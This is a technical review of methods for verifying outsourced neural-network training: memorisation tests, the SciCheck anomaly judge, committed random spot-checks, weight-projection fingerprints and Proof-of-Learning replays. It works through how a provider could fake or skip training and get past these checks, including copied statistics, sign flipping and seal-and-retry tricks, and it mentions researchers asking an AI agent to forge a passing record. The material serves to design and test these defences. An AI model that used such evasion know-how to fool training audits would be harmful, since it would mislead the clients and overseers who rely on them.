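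The denominator is 10% by construction. Suppose only 0.2% of examples fall below the mark when the model has trained on them. An honest segment then has λ = 0.02. If the provider skipped half the segment's examples, that half should behave like held-back examples. The share below the mark is then half of 10% plus half of 0.2%, or 5.1%, and λ is 0.51. In general, λ should be at least as large as the skipped share.

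A provider could replace the skipped examples with extra passes over the others so that the number of steps looked right. The skipped examples would still behave like held-back ones, so λ should still reveal the gap. This makes λ a natural check on a provider who was supposed to use 100,000 examples but used 50,000.

Choi and colleagues simulated GPT-2 runs that skipped 0, 5, 50 or 95% of the data. Using 1% of the data and repeating the test with 20 random seeds, they could consistently distinguish honest segments from those missing as little as 5%. They use λ to decide which segments to replay, because some examples leave little trace even after training, so a high λ does not prove that data is missing.

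The method worked less well on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, where λ was high even for honest training. For the versions with 410 million and 1 billion weights, λ was low, as it should be. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, λ for honest segments of the 1-billion-weight model rose to about 0.05, so a verifier trying to detect a 5% shortfall would need more frequent checkpoints.

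The tests take little compute. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on 1% of the segment's examples at two checkpoints, and on two comparison sets of the same size. That makes four loss computations for every 100 training examples. Choi and colleagues assume that computing a loss takes a third as much compute as training on the example, so the tests take 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

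The verifier computes all these losses itself from the checkpoints and the data, so a forger can't just write down a low loss. The forger needs weights that fit the segment's examples unusually well, and the obvious way to get them is to train on those examples. Choi and colleagues mention that a forger could use less computation by mixing two checkpoints and then briefly fine-tuning each mixture on the right data. They expect the extra movement of the weights to reveal the forgery, but they did not test this, so it is unclear how little training a forger could do without being detected.

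### What later work found about memorisation

Choi and colleagues found that the memorisation signal was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small, and in the 70-million-weight model it had almost gone by the last checkpoints. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the Pythia models. The immediate effect of training on a batch was stronger early in the run and rose and fell with the learning rate, although memorisation in the finished models was strongest for the last batches. A provider who wanted to skip some of the data would therefore do best to skip it late in the run, when the jump at the next checkpoint is smallest.

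The signal also appears in models much larger than GPT-2, even after fine-tuning. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether one model derives from another. They computed the probability a suspect model gave each of the original model's training examples, and checked whether examples seen later in training tended to get higher probabilities. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open family, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong had a chance of at most about one in 100 million of arising by luck. A separately trained Pythia model, whose data came in a different order, showed almost no correlation.

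This test could give a client evidence that the delivered model came from a particular run. It would be much less useful for checking whether the provider finished the run, because a provider who trained on only the first 70% of the data would still leave a trace of the order of that 70%.

A memorisation test can miss data that the provider adds without declaring it, because the verifier can only test examples it knows about. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment of a GPT-2 run, and in another test added 5% program code from GitHub. Their memorisation test detected neither addition. The weights did move further than usual in the altered segment, and replaying that segment exposed the change. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in only a few segments could escape both checks.

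Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, confirmed this in their own experiments, where they inserted, removed or replaced training sequences. They compared the statistical test with a system that fingerprints the weights at every step and recomputes 1% of the steps. The statistical test had lower detection rates and could not reliably detect added data. Training on undeclared data uses more of the provider's computing, so failing to detect it matters more to a client worried about sabotage than to one worried about being overcharged.

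The scheme also needs the whole dataset in advance. Choi and colleagues derive the run's random seed from a fingerprint of the data, so changing one character of one example completely changes the order of the training examples. This makes it very hard to construct a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the requirement rules out online learning and reinforcement learning, where the data are only created during training. A client who orders fine-tuning on a fixed dataset avoids this problem, but the number of epochs could cause another. The order test needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, and Choi and colleagues warn that the tests may need changes for models that make many passes over a small dataset.

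### A statistical judge for gradient records

Checkpoints are large, and the provider may not want to hand them over. SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues presented in November 2026, has one layer that needs no checkpoints. They designed it for scientists who check each other's training runs, but the roles match those of a provider and a verifier. The provider publishes a full description of the run before training and records a short list of statistics at every step. The verifier follows the same description to do a reference run on its own share of the data, and compares the two records.

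Each step has 13 statistics, plus the size of the gradient in each layer. Some track progress, such as the loss, its change since the last step, the overall size of the weights and how far they moved. The others describe the gradient, for example its size, the share of its entries that are positive and how lopsided their distribution is. All are totals or averages over many weights, so the verifier can compare networks that started from different random values. For the largest network in the experiments, which had about 500,000 weights and trained for about 33,000 steps, the whole record holds roughly as many numbers as one copy of the weights.

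The verifier trains an anomaly model on the reference record. The model, a neural network called an Anomaly Transformer, learns to reconstruct windows of 30 consecutive steps. Each step's score combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how the step relates to its neighbours. The verifier sets a limit on this score so that only 1% of the steps in a held-back part of its own run exceed it. The verifier then rejects a submitted run if too many of its steps exceed the limit. The first experiments allowed up to 30%.

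The judge also uses a measure called the effective signal. If ḡ is the average of all the entries in a gradient and σ² is their variance, it is

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

The verifier rejects a run if the run's average η is less than 40% of the verifier's own average. This is meant to catch sign flipping, where the provider sabotages training by reversing the direction of some weight updates.

The effect of sign flipping on η can be worked out exactly. The average of the squared entries, q, equals ḡ² + σ², so η = ḡ² / q. Flipping the sign of an entry leaves its square alone, and q stays the same. If each entry gᵢ flips with probability s, its expected value becomes

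(1 − s) × gᵢ + s × (−gᵢ) = (1 − 2s) × gᵢ

The average of all the entries therefore shrinks to about (1 − 2s) × ḡ. Because η contains the square of the average, it falls to about

η′ ≈ (1 − 2s)² × η

Suppose the average ḡ is 0.01 and q is 0.001, so η is 0.1. Flipping 10% of the signs reduces ḡ to 0.008 and η to 0.064. Flipping 30% reduces η to 0.016, and flipping half reduces it to practically zero. The approximation leaves out a term of 4s(1 − s)/n, where s is the fraction of signs flipped and n is the number of weights. This term comes from the random choice of which signs flip, and with 100,000 weights it is at most 0.00001.

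With a cutoff of 40%, the formula predicts that the check will start to catch sign flipping when s is between 0.14 and 0.18, depending on the network. The experimental results matched this prediction. The check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. At 10%, it caught no runs for two types of network and 29% of runs for the third.

The calculation assumes that the provider reports the statistics of the gradients it actually applied. A saboteur could record the statistics before flipping the gradients' signs. Sign flipping also saves no computing, so the formula is of little use to a client worried about missing epochs.

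### How well the judge did

Nguyen and colleagues tested a fully connected network that separates signal from background in particle-physics data, a classifier for small photos of cats and dogs, and an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They tested each at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights, and all trained for 25 epochs. The provider used 85% of the data, and the verifier used 30% of the provider's share but took the same number of steps.

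The provider could cheat by flipping the signs of some gradient entries, corrupting some training examples (for instance by switching their labels), or fabricating the record of some steps. Each form of cheating affected 10, 30 or 50% of the entries, examples or steps. For each form and percentage, the judge assessed five dishonest runs and 15 honest ones.

A judge that rejected all 20 runs would catch the five dishonest ones, so its recall would be 1, its precision 5/20 = 0.25, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, 0.40. At its initial settings, SciCheck's judge had F1 scores of 0.28, 0.41 and 0.32 on the three types of network, which are below or barely above 0.40. This comparison makes the judge look worse than it was, because it rejected at most 1.5% of honest runs. Its limit on anomalous steps was too loose. Rejection required 30% of a run's steps to be anomalous, and honest runs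 had only 2 to 4%, so the anomaly model rejected almost nothing.

The researchers then adjusted the settings separately for each type of network, requiring the judge to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. They chose the settings using two random seeds and measured the F1 score on a third. For comparison, they did the same with two standard methods of finding outliers, the Isolation Forest and the One-Class SVM. The F1 scores after calibration were as follows.

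| Detector | Fully connected network | Image classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly model and effective signal (SciCheck) | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |
| Effective signal only | 0.460 | 0.420 | 0.535 |
| Anomaly model only | 0.404 | 0.108 | 0.489 |
| One-Class SVM and effective signal | 0.511 | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| Isolation Forest and effective signal | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.597 |
| Rejecting every run | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

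Much of the performance comes from the effective signal, a one-line formula. When all the methods use that formula, the elaborate anomaly model beats the simpler ones by a small margin, and by almost nothing for the autoencoder. The anomaly model helped most with the fully connected network, where it detected corrupted labels.

The scores are averages over nine combinations of cheating method and strength, three of which are fabricated records. A detector that caught every sign-flipped and corrupted run, accepted every honest run and missed every fabricated one would score 6/9, or 0.67. The judge's score of 0.609 on the autoencoder is slightly below that.

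The verifier's reference run is as long as the provider's run, and checking a submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network. The outcome also depends on that single reference run, and most of the wrong rejections on the third seed came from one unusual reference run for each type of network. When the verifier trained for the same number of epochs as the provider instead of the same number of steps, the effective-signal check rejected 8.9% of honest runs of the fully connected network, up from none.

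### Why fabricated records passed

The fabricated records came from a provider that trained for the first 90, 70 or 50% of the steps and then stopped. For the remaining steps, it repeated the statistics from its last genuine epoch with a little random noise added. This form of cheating is the closest to what a client fears, because the provider skips up to half the computing.

To test how well each detector told these records from honest ones, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen fabricated run got a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest run. This would happen 100% of the time with a perfect detector and 50% of the time with random scores. With the anomaly model, the Isolation Forest and the One-Class SVM, it happened at most 56% of the time on every type of network. The scores overlap so much that no threshold would give a useful test. The anomaly model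 could detect other problems. It ranked runs with corrupted data above honest ones 98% of the time for the fully connected network and every time for the autoencoder.

SciCheck separately checks for copied stretches. It compares the statistics at each step with those exactly one epoch earlier and counts a step as copied if they differ by at most 2% of the typical difference between neighbouring steps. The forger's noise was about 10% of the normal variation, so the check never rejected a run. A looser limit would have caught these records, but a forger can add more noise. Nguyen and colleagues concede that noise as large as the natural variation would evade the check.

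The detectors failed because nearly all the numbers were genuine. The anomaly model takes 30 steps at a time, and one epoch of the fully connected network has more than 1,300, so each window of the repeated epoch contains only real training data. The only sign that something is wrong is that the run as a whole has stopped making progress. Comparing each step with the same stage of the reference run might reveal this, at least when the provider stopped halfway.

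That improvement would not help against a provider who copies the statistics of a complete honest run, perhaps one from an earlier customer with the same settings. Such a record belongs to the same population as the records the verifier wants to accept. If a test rejects 5% of honest runs, it will also reject about 5% of these copies, and a stricter test raises both rates. This holds for any test that uses only the submitted statistics. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who submits statistics from a separate honest run will pass their judge. In their full system, almost all the detection came from re-running parts of the training.

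VERITRAIN did much better against fabricated records, but the forgeries it was tested on, such as random values and fitted curves, were cruder. They contained numbers that real training would be unlikely to produce, whereas SciCheck's forger reused numbers from real training on the same job. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues did not try their statistical tests on genuine weights from another run of the same task.

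SciCheck's statistics are easier to fake than VERITRAIN's weights in one respect, because they are not tied to a particular model. The last set of weights in a VERITRAIN record is the model the client receives, so a provider who submits another customer's run must also deliver that customer's model. With SciCheck, the provider can send a convincing record of one run and deliver the result of another, or a barely trained model.

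The tests of Choi and colleagues tie the record to the job more closely, since they use the client's own data and the verifier measures the losses. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar link for SciCheck, which they have not yet built. Whenever the verifier re-runs a segment, it would also recompute its statistics and compare them with those the provider submitted. Copied statistics would then fail in any segment the verifier chose.

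## What a random sample of steps or weights can guarantee

A verifier who recomputes a few randomly chosen segments can calculate beforehand how likely it is to catch a provider who skipped part of the run. This calculation holds only if the provider committed to its whole record before it could know which segments the verifier would choose.

### Commit first, then draw

Suppose the example job of 3,000 steps is divided into 60 segments of 50 steps, and the client announces at the start that it will replay segments 7, 31 and 52. The provider can invent starting weights for those three, compute 50 real steps from each, and make up everything else. Every replay will match, because a replay starts from whatever checkpoint the provider recorded, yet the provider will have done only 5% of the work. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019), an early system for checking outsourced training, warned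 of this. Its client picks the steps to check only after receiving a fingerprint of the weights for every step.

Berghoff described the same sequence in 2020 and called it partial verification. The provider builds a hash tree over the network's design, the training procedure, the numbering of the data and a series of checkpoints. With each checkpoint, it records the step number and a list of the examples used between it and the next checkpoint. The provider signs the root, and the verifier then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the provider hands over both checkpoints and the data used between them so that the verifier can replay that part of the training. The provider has to disclose only a small part of the data, which matters if the data are confidential.

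The method is older than its use in machine learning. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) credits Du and colleagues with a scheme of this kind for grid computing, where many separate computers share one large job. That job applied a function to every item on a list, so a checker could recompute any item without recomputing the others. But a training step needs the weights that the previous step produced, so the commitment has to cover the intermediate weights as well as the final ones.

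### Where the random choice comes from

If the provider draws the sample, it can pick segments it knows to be sound. If the sample depends only on the Merkle root, the provider can do almost as well by changing one irrelevant byte in the record, recomputing the root, and repeating until the root selects no faked segments. If a random sample would miss every faked segment 5% of the time, this takes about 20 tries, and each try takes only a few hashes.

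The sample must therefore be chosen using outside randomness that appears after the provider commits to its record. The verifier could supply it, but then nobody else could tell whether the sample was fair, which matters if the two sides dispute payment. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose using a public randomness beacon in *ReplayAudit*, their system for checking outsourced fine-tuning. The beacon is a network of independent computers that jointly publishes a new random number every few seconds. After the provider seals its record, the next number published is hashed together with the record's fingerprint to determine the sample. Their prototype instead uses randomness generated on the local machine.

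A provider might still seal several versions of its record and present only the one whose random sample is most favorable to it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate how much this helps in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. If a verifier checks 100 of 1,000 items and ten are bad, a provider with one attempt escapes detection 35% of the time. With five hidden attempts, at least one escapes 88% of the time. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit beforehand and having independent servers register only one commitment under that name.

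The provider also sees the public number when everyone else does. If the draw hits a faked segment, the provider could blame a network failure and ask to start again. Karamuk and colleagues have the verifier query the servers for what was registered under the agreed name, and treat an abandoned audit as a failed one. A client could write the same rule into its contract, allowing one seal per job and no second draw.

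### Why the draws must not run out early

Keeping every checkpoint until the end takes a lot of storage. In SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, the provider commits to one epoch at a time. After each commitment, the provider learns which of that epoch's segments the verifier has chosen, keeps those and deletes the others. In their experiments, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

They also point out that because the total number of checks is fixed, the provider knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. In a run of many epochs with three checks, the last check falls on average about three quarters of the way through. A provider who trains honestly until then can fake the rest at no risk. With ten checks, the unchecked stretch at the end averages about 9% of the run.

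The provider could keep everything until it has committed to the whole run, or the verifier could stop fixing the total number of checks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with the same small probability, so that the provider can't use past draws to predict future ones. If a run has 500 segments and each has a 2% chance of being checked, the verifier will replay ten on average and usually between 4 and 16. This only slightly reduces the chance of catching the provider. If 50 of the 500 segments are fake, the chance is 64%, compared with about 65% for exactly ten checks.

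### How many segments to check

Suppose a provider faked a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − s. The provider gets away with it only if all k are genuine, so

chance of catching the provider = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the segments are fake, one random check misses them 90% of the time, and two checks miss them 81% of the time. The verifier needs 29 checks to catch the provider at least 95% of the time. If 90% of the segments are fake, two checks catch the provider 99% of the time.

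| Share of segments faked | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Zhao and colleagues give figures of 10 and 14 checks for a server that claims 100,000 steps but performs 70,000. Each figure is one more than the formula requires.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the length of the run. If 10% of the segments are fraudulent, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 1,000 segments or a million. The verifier therefore checks a smaller fraction of a longer run.

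The formula slightly understates the verifier's chances, because a sensible verifier never checks the same segment twice. Every genuine segment it draws leaves a higher share of fakes among the rest. If b of n segments are fake, the exact chance of missing them all is

(n − b)/n × (n − b − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − b − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

Xia and colleagues apply this to a verifier who checks 10 of 200 steps. The chance of finding at least one bad step is 5% if one step is bad, 23% if five are, and 41% if ten are. The simple formula gives 40% for ten bad steps, so the correction is small unless the verifier checks a large part of the run.

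In the example job, a provider who trains for one epoch instead of three has 20 genuine segments and 40 fake ones. Three checks miss all the fakes with probability 20/60 × 19/59 × 18/58, or 3.3%. Five checks miss them all 0.3% of the time and require the verifier to rerun 250 of the 3,000 steps.

### What the formula means for a provider out to save money

Skipping more work saves more but makes detection more likely. Suppose the client pays a price P only if every check passes, and honest training costs the provider C. A provider who fakes a share s spends C(1 − s), if faking is free, and its average profit is

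P × (1 − s)^k − C × (1 − s)

With a single check, a provider that skips a fraction s of the work earns an average profit of (1 − s) × (P − C), which is always less than the honest profit of P − C. If the price is 100 and the cost 80, an honest provider earns 20. One that skips half the work spends 40 and gets paid half the time, for an average profit of 10. With three checks, it gets paid one time in eight and loses 27.5 on average. A few replays can therefore make skipping work less profitable than doing it all, as long as the client can withhold payment. They don't have this effect if the client has paid in advance and has no prospect of a refund.

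If a saboteur alters only one segment, the chance of catching it equals the share of the run that the verifier checks. Nguyen and colleagues checked ten segments per run, which gave a chance of between 1.5% and 12%. In Berghoff's example, the verifier checks 50 of the 2,500 transitions between checkpoints, and an attacker who falsifies five transitions escapes 90% of the time. He adds that a single falsified transition could hide many more training steps than the provider declared, and a large amount of poisoned data.

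Later weights don't reveal the sabotage either. Xia and colleagues point out that after one bad step, the provider can compute all the following steps correctly from the altered weights. Only that one transition is false, even though every checkpoint after it differs from what honest training would have produced.

### Shorter segments or more of them

A verifier prepared to recompute 300 steps of the example job could replay 6 segments of 50 steps or 30 segments of 10. If the provider faked one tenth of the run in a continuous stretch, the verifier would catch it about 48% of the time with the 6 long segments and about 96% of the time with the 30 short ones. Short segments check more places in the run with the same amount of computing, but they require 300 checkpoints instead of 60.

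The difference disappears if the false steps are scattered. With ten false steps in ten different places, the verifier has about a two-thirds chance of catching at least one under either plan, because a long segment fails if any of its 50 steps is false. Short segments are better for catching skipped epochs, which come in long stretches, if the provider has enough storage.

### Steering the sample towards suspicious steps

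Verifiers often want to check odd-looking steps first, as Navarro and colleagues did with unusually large weight changes. Berghoff had earlier suggested sampling such transitions with higher probability, but saw that an attacker could alter the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change evenly.

Xia and colleagues limit this risk by splitting the sample. They rank the steps by how unusual the reported loss and weight changes are, spend 80% of the checks on the top 15% of steps, and draw the rest from all the steps not yet chosen. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, eight go to the 30 most unusual steps and two go to any of the 192 steps not yet chosen. If ten steps are bad and five of them are among those 30, the formula gives an 83% chance of finding at least one, compared with 41% for a plain random sample. If none are among the 30, only the last two checks can find them, and the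 chance is 10%.

The provider writes the reports that determine the ranking, so a careful cheat can steer the ranking away from the cheating. Only the part of the sample chosen without using those reports carries a guarantee.

### What has to be true of the record

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a faked segment. This is nearly true when the provider did none of the segment's computation, but Nguyen and colleagues found that a partly computed segment can pass if the tolerance is loose.

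It also assumes that the provider had to fake as many segments as it skipped. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent, a constant learning rate and the same batch order in every epoch. The provider could then train for one epoch and submit its 20 segments three times. All 60 would pass a replay, although the provider did only a third of the training.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own protocol, which would let a provider commit to the segments of one run and deliver the model from another. The verifier can close this gap with little computation by comparing fingerprints to check that the first segment starts from the agreed base model, each later segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last segment ends at the delivered model. The verifier should check every link, because a random sample would probably miss a single false one.

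The provider in the repeated-epoch example could still get around the comparison by falsely recording that the last segment of an epoch ended back at the base model. Only two of the 60 segments would be false, and replaying three segments would catch at least one of them 10% of the time. Using a new data order for each epoch prevents this, because replaying the second epoch's batches from one of the first epoch's checkpoints would no longer produce the next checkpoint. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, the client chooses the random seed that sets the order and checks that the batches differ.

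A provider can commit to weights it made up, so the existence of commitments doesn't prove that training took place. Jin and colleagues argue that it does when the provider cuts epochs, but their figures for sampling are a better guide to what a client can detect. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of the computation are false and the client checks ten at random, it detects the fraud about 65% of the time.

### Checking a sample of the weights

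A checkpoint of a large model has billions of weights, so a verifier may want to compare only some of them. The same reasoning applies. If a share f of the weights is wrong and the verifier compares m randomly chosen ones with their correct values, it finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

If one weight in a thousand is wrong, comparing about 3,000 randomly chosen weights will reveal an error 95% of the time, whatever the size of the model. If only one weight in a model of 4 billion has been altered, a random sample of 1,000 would include it one time in 4 million, and a 95% chance of finding it would require checking 95% of all the weights.

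All this depends on the checker knowing the correct values, as it does in some other settings. *Provable data possession at untrusted stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can test whether a storage company still has its file by sampling random blocks. The client, which originally had the file, keeps a small amount of information to check the answers against. Similarly, a client who orders LoRA fine-tuning knows what the original weights should be, because they are supposed to stay fixed. It can compare a random sample of them with the published base model without replaying any training.

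The weights that training changes have no such reference copy. The correct new value of a weight depends on its slope, and the slope depends on the rest of the network. Take a network with two weights, whose output for an input x is w₂ × w₁ × x. If the wanted output is y and the loss is half the squared error, the slope for w₁ is

(w₂ × w₁ × x − y) × w₂ × x

Suppose x and y are both 1 and w₁ is 0.5. If w₂ is 2, the output is right and the slope is 0, so w₁ should stay where it is. If w₂ is 1, the slope is −0.5, so w₁ should rise. Nobody can tell whether the provider updated w₁ correctly without knowing w₂.

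In a large model, the verifier has to run the batch through all the layers to get the error, then work back from the output to the layer that contains the sampled weight. This is practically the whole step for a weight in the first layer, while for one in the last layer the verifier skips most of the backward pass but still runs the full forward pass. Sampling weights therefore saves storage and data transfer but very little computing. Sampling worked in VERITRAIN without correct values only because its test compares the general pattern of the weight changes with a reference run.

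Once someone has done the replay, a small sample of weights is usually enough to detect skipped training. A skipped segment leaves nearly every trained weight wrong by more than rounding error, so f is close to 1. Sampling is weak against a saboteur who changes a few chosen weights.

### Compressing all the weights into a fingerprint

A verifier can avoid this weakness by comparing numbers that depend on every weight. A hash is one such number, but the smallest rounding difference changes it completely, while a weighted sum changes only a little. VeriML reduces the weights after each step to one sum with random coefficients and hashes the result. A plain sum would not distinguish the weights 0.5 and 0.3 from 0.6 and 0.2, but with coefficients 2 and 3 the sums are 1.9 and 1.8.

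A provider who knows the coefficients can still hide a change. If the first two coefficients are 2 and 3, for example, raising the first weight by 0.3 and lowering the second by 0.2 leaves the sum the same. Zhao and colleagues allow the provider to know the coefficients in advance, so a single sum is weak protection against deliberate tampering.

Tracking more sums makes it harder for the provider to hide changes to the weights. Suppose the verifier tracks two sums over three weights, 2a + 3b + c and a − b + 2c. If the provider changes only two of the weights, at least one sum changes. To keep both sums the same, it has to change all three weights in fixed proportions, for example a by −0.014, b by +0.006 and c by +0.010.

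Liu and Sharma build Training Witnesses on this principle. For each weight matrix, they fix a set of random directions at right angles to one another and multiply every row by them. A row of 1,000 weights might become 100 sums. This operation, called a projection, is fast enough to run at every training step. Because the directions are random, any 100 weights in the row affect the sums independently of one another, so a change must alter at least 101 weights in that row to leave all the sums the same.

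### Combining the fingerprint with rare replays

The projection alone would not catch a provider who skips a step, because the provider can project the unchanged weights and record the result. Somebody has to recompute some of the steps to learn what the sums should have been.

In Training Witnesses, a program running beside the training on the provider's machine records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after every step, and a fingerprint of the batch. It signs each record and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or insert a step. The fingerprints taken after one step must equal those taken before the next, which prevents the provider from swapping the weights in between.

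Once a step's fingerprints are in the record, a random number computed from the record and a secret key decides whether the program replays the step. In the experiments, each step had a 1% chance of being replayed. The key changes after every use, so the provider can't try out variations until it gets a favourable number. Each decision is independent of the others, so there is no limit on the number of draws.

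To replay a step, the program recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, loads a saved copy of the old optimizer state, and repeats the computation. It compares the projections, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with what the provider produced. The client later checks the record, which takes little memory, and applies the same projection to the delivered model to confirm that it came from the run.

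To pass a replay of a skipped step, a provider would need the correct projections for it, and the obvious way to get them is to do the step. Each skipped step therefore has about a 1% chance of exposing the provider. A provider who skips 300 of the 3,000 steps in the example job gets caught 95% of the time, and one who skips 2,000 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker against a small, deliberate change that doesn't affect the projections. If 101 of a model's 2.02 billion weights were altered, that would be one in 20 million. Even if the program replayed that step, comparing a single random weight would almost certainly miss the change. Liu and Sharma prove only that the chance of detection grows with the number of altered weights, so the case for the system against this kind of sabotage depends on experiments.

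### What the experiments found

Liu and Sharma tested replacing, adding and removing training sequences. They almost always detected these changes at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, and the measured detection rates matched the theory almost exactly. The removal test is the closest to a provider leaving out part of the client's data. They did not test a provider who skips whole steps. The projection also almost always detected random changes scattered over the weights of a model with 100 million parameters.

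They then acted as an attacker who knows the projection, trying to change that model's answers on some 64-token sequences while keeping its answers on others. They allowed only weight changes that would leave the projection unchanged in exact arithmetic. The check still detected every attempt they report, at a relative tolerance of one part in 100,000, probably because of rounding errors. A more careful attacker might be able to reduce those errors. However, the more tightly they held the projection fixed, the harder it became to change the chosen answers without spoiling the others.

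The system added modest overhead for the provider. For a language model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Much of the extra copying happened while the GPUs were exchanging data. The system did not change the training, and a small test run had exactly the same losses with and without it.

The client doesn't have to store checkpoints or replay anything, but has to trust a program on a machine that the provider controls. The prototype hides the program's secret keys by scrambling its code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the provider can't extract the code, change it or imitate its behaviour. Part of the program runs in the same Python process as the provider's training code, and they describe their protection there as best-effort. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and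 asked it to produce a false record that would pass, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the scrambling is unbreakable. They suggest replacing the scrambling with a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, which would remove the assumption but run more slowly.

A commercial provider would have a strong reason to attack the program, since breaking it once could let the provider cheat every customer who relies on it. A client can avoid that risk by replaying segments on its own hardware.

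## Experiments that re-run parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the basic procedure for checking a training run by replaying parts of it. The procedure was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let a model owner check the work of outside computers that share a training job. A client with an outside provider is in much the same position as the owner in the second case.

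### What the provider logs and what the verifier replays

For every step, the provider logs which examples were in the batch, a fingerprint of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. Every k steps it also saves the weights. It encrypts the finished log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. A provider with confidential data can hold back the examples until the verifier asks for them, because the fingerprints prevent it from swapping in others later.

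The verifier first checks where the run started. If the provider began with an already trained model, it must supply a log for that model too, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. If the provider claims a random start, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each layer to see whether the weights could plausibly be random draws from the claimed distribution. The test is sensitive enough that the weights of one image classifier failed it after seven training steps on average, and those of another after a single step, when both classifiers were still barely better than guessing. For fine-tuning of a public model, the check is easier because the client can compare the first checkpoint with the published weights.

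The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q segments with the largest movement in each epoch. For each one it loads the starting checkpoint, runs k steps with the logged batches and settings, and accepts the result if

distance(replayed weights, logged weights) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. The distance can be the straight-line distance or another measure, such as the sum of the absolute differences.

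In the main experiments, a run had 200 epochs of 390 steps. A verifier who replayed one segment of 12 steps per epoch would recompute 2,400 of 78,000 steps, or 3.1%. The provider would still have to reveal nearly all of its data. If S is the number of steps per epoch and E the number of epochs, the verifier can expect to see this share of the examples:

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

That comes to 99.8% over 200 epochs, because each epoch exposes a different 3%. Over three epochs of fine-tuning it would be 9%.

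Each replay also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider. If an honest segment passes 99.9% of the time, 200 honest segments will all pass only about 82% of the time.

The segments have to be short because small numerical differences add up. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photos and then replayed the training with the same starting weights and batches. After one step, the replay was off by about a thousandth of the distance between two independently trained networks. After all 200 epochs, it was off by 0.955 times that distance.

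### Why a forged log should cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues mainly considered a thief who has the finished model and needs a log that leads to it. One approach is to work backwards. Given the weights Wₜ after a step, the thief looks for weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − η × slope(Wₜ₋₁) = Wₜ

The unknown weights also determine the slope, so for a deep network there is no known formula for them. The thief has to guess the weights, compute the slope there, and check whether the equation holds. Computing the slope once takes about as much work as one training step, so going back 10,000 steps should take at least as much work as training for 10,000 steps.

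The thief could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps back. In tests on a small network, the replay error grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. Going back 50 steps from a model trained for 50 steps also produced weights that failed the test for random starting values, so they were not a believable starting point. Jia and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training.

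The thief could instead join two genuine logs, one that runs for a while from a random start and one that ends at a slightly fine-tuned copy of the stolen model. Only the transition between them would be false. A verifier who replayed as many random steps as there are epochs would find it one time in 390. But the weights moved about as far in that transition as the distance between two unrelated networks, and much farther than in any real update, so a verifier who checked the largest movements first would find it immediately. This is the main argument for picking segments by how far the weights move. Jia and colleagues conceded that a forger who knew how many segments the verifier would pick could get around this rule, and suggested also checking some random segments.

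Later security analyses, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that an adversary can produce logs that pass the check using less computation than honest training requires.

Unlike the thief, a provider who skipped epochs has no finished model to work back from. Its simplest false record would include segments it never computed. Picking the segments where the weights moved most is a poor way to find these, because their weights did not move at all and they would rank last.

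### The spot-check in SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues kept the replay and drew the segments at random. Their provider divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment it saves the starting weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random image alterations, the list of batches and the weights at the end. It commits to these files with a Merkle root for each epoch. The verifier draws ten segments and does the following for each:

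1. It checks the files against the Merkle root.
2. It loads the starting state and runs 50 steps on the agreed data with the recorded batches.
3. It compares its result with the weights the provider recorded at the end of the segment.

The error is the distance between the replay and the record, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay:

error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

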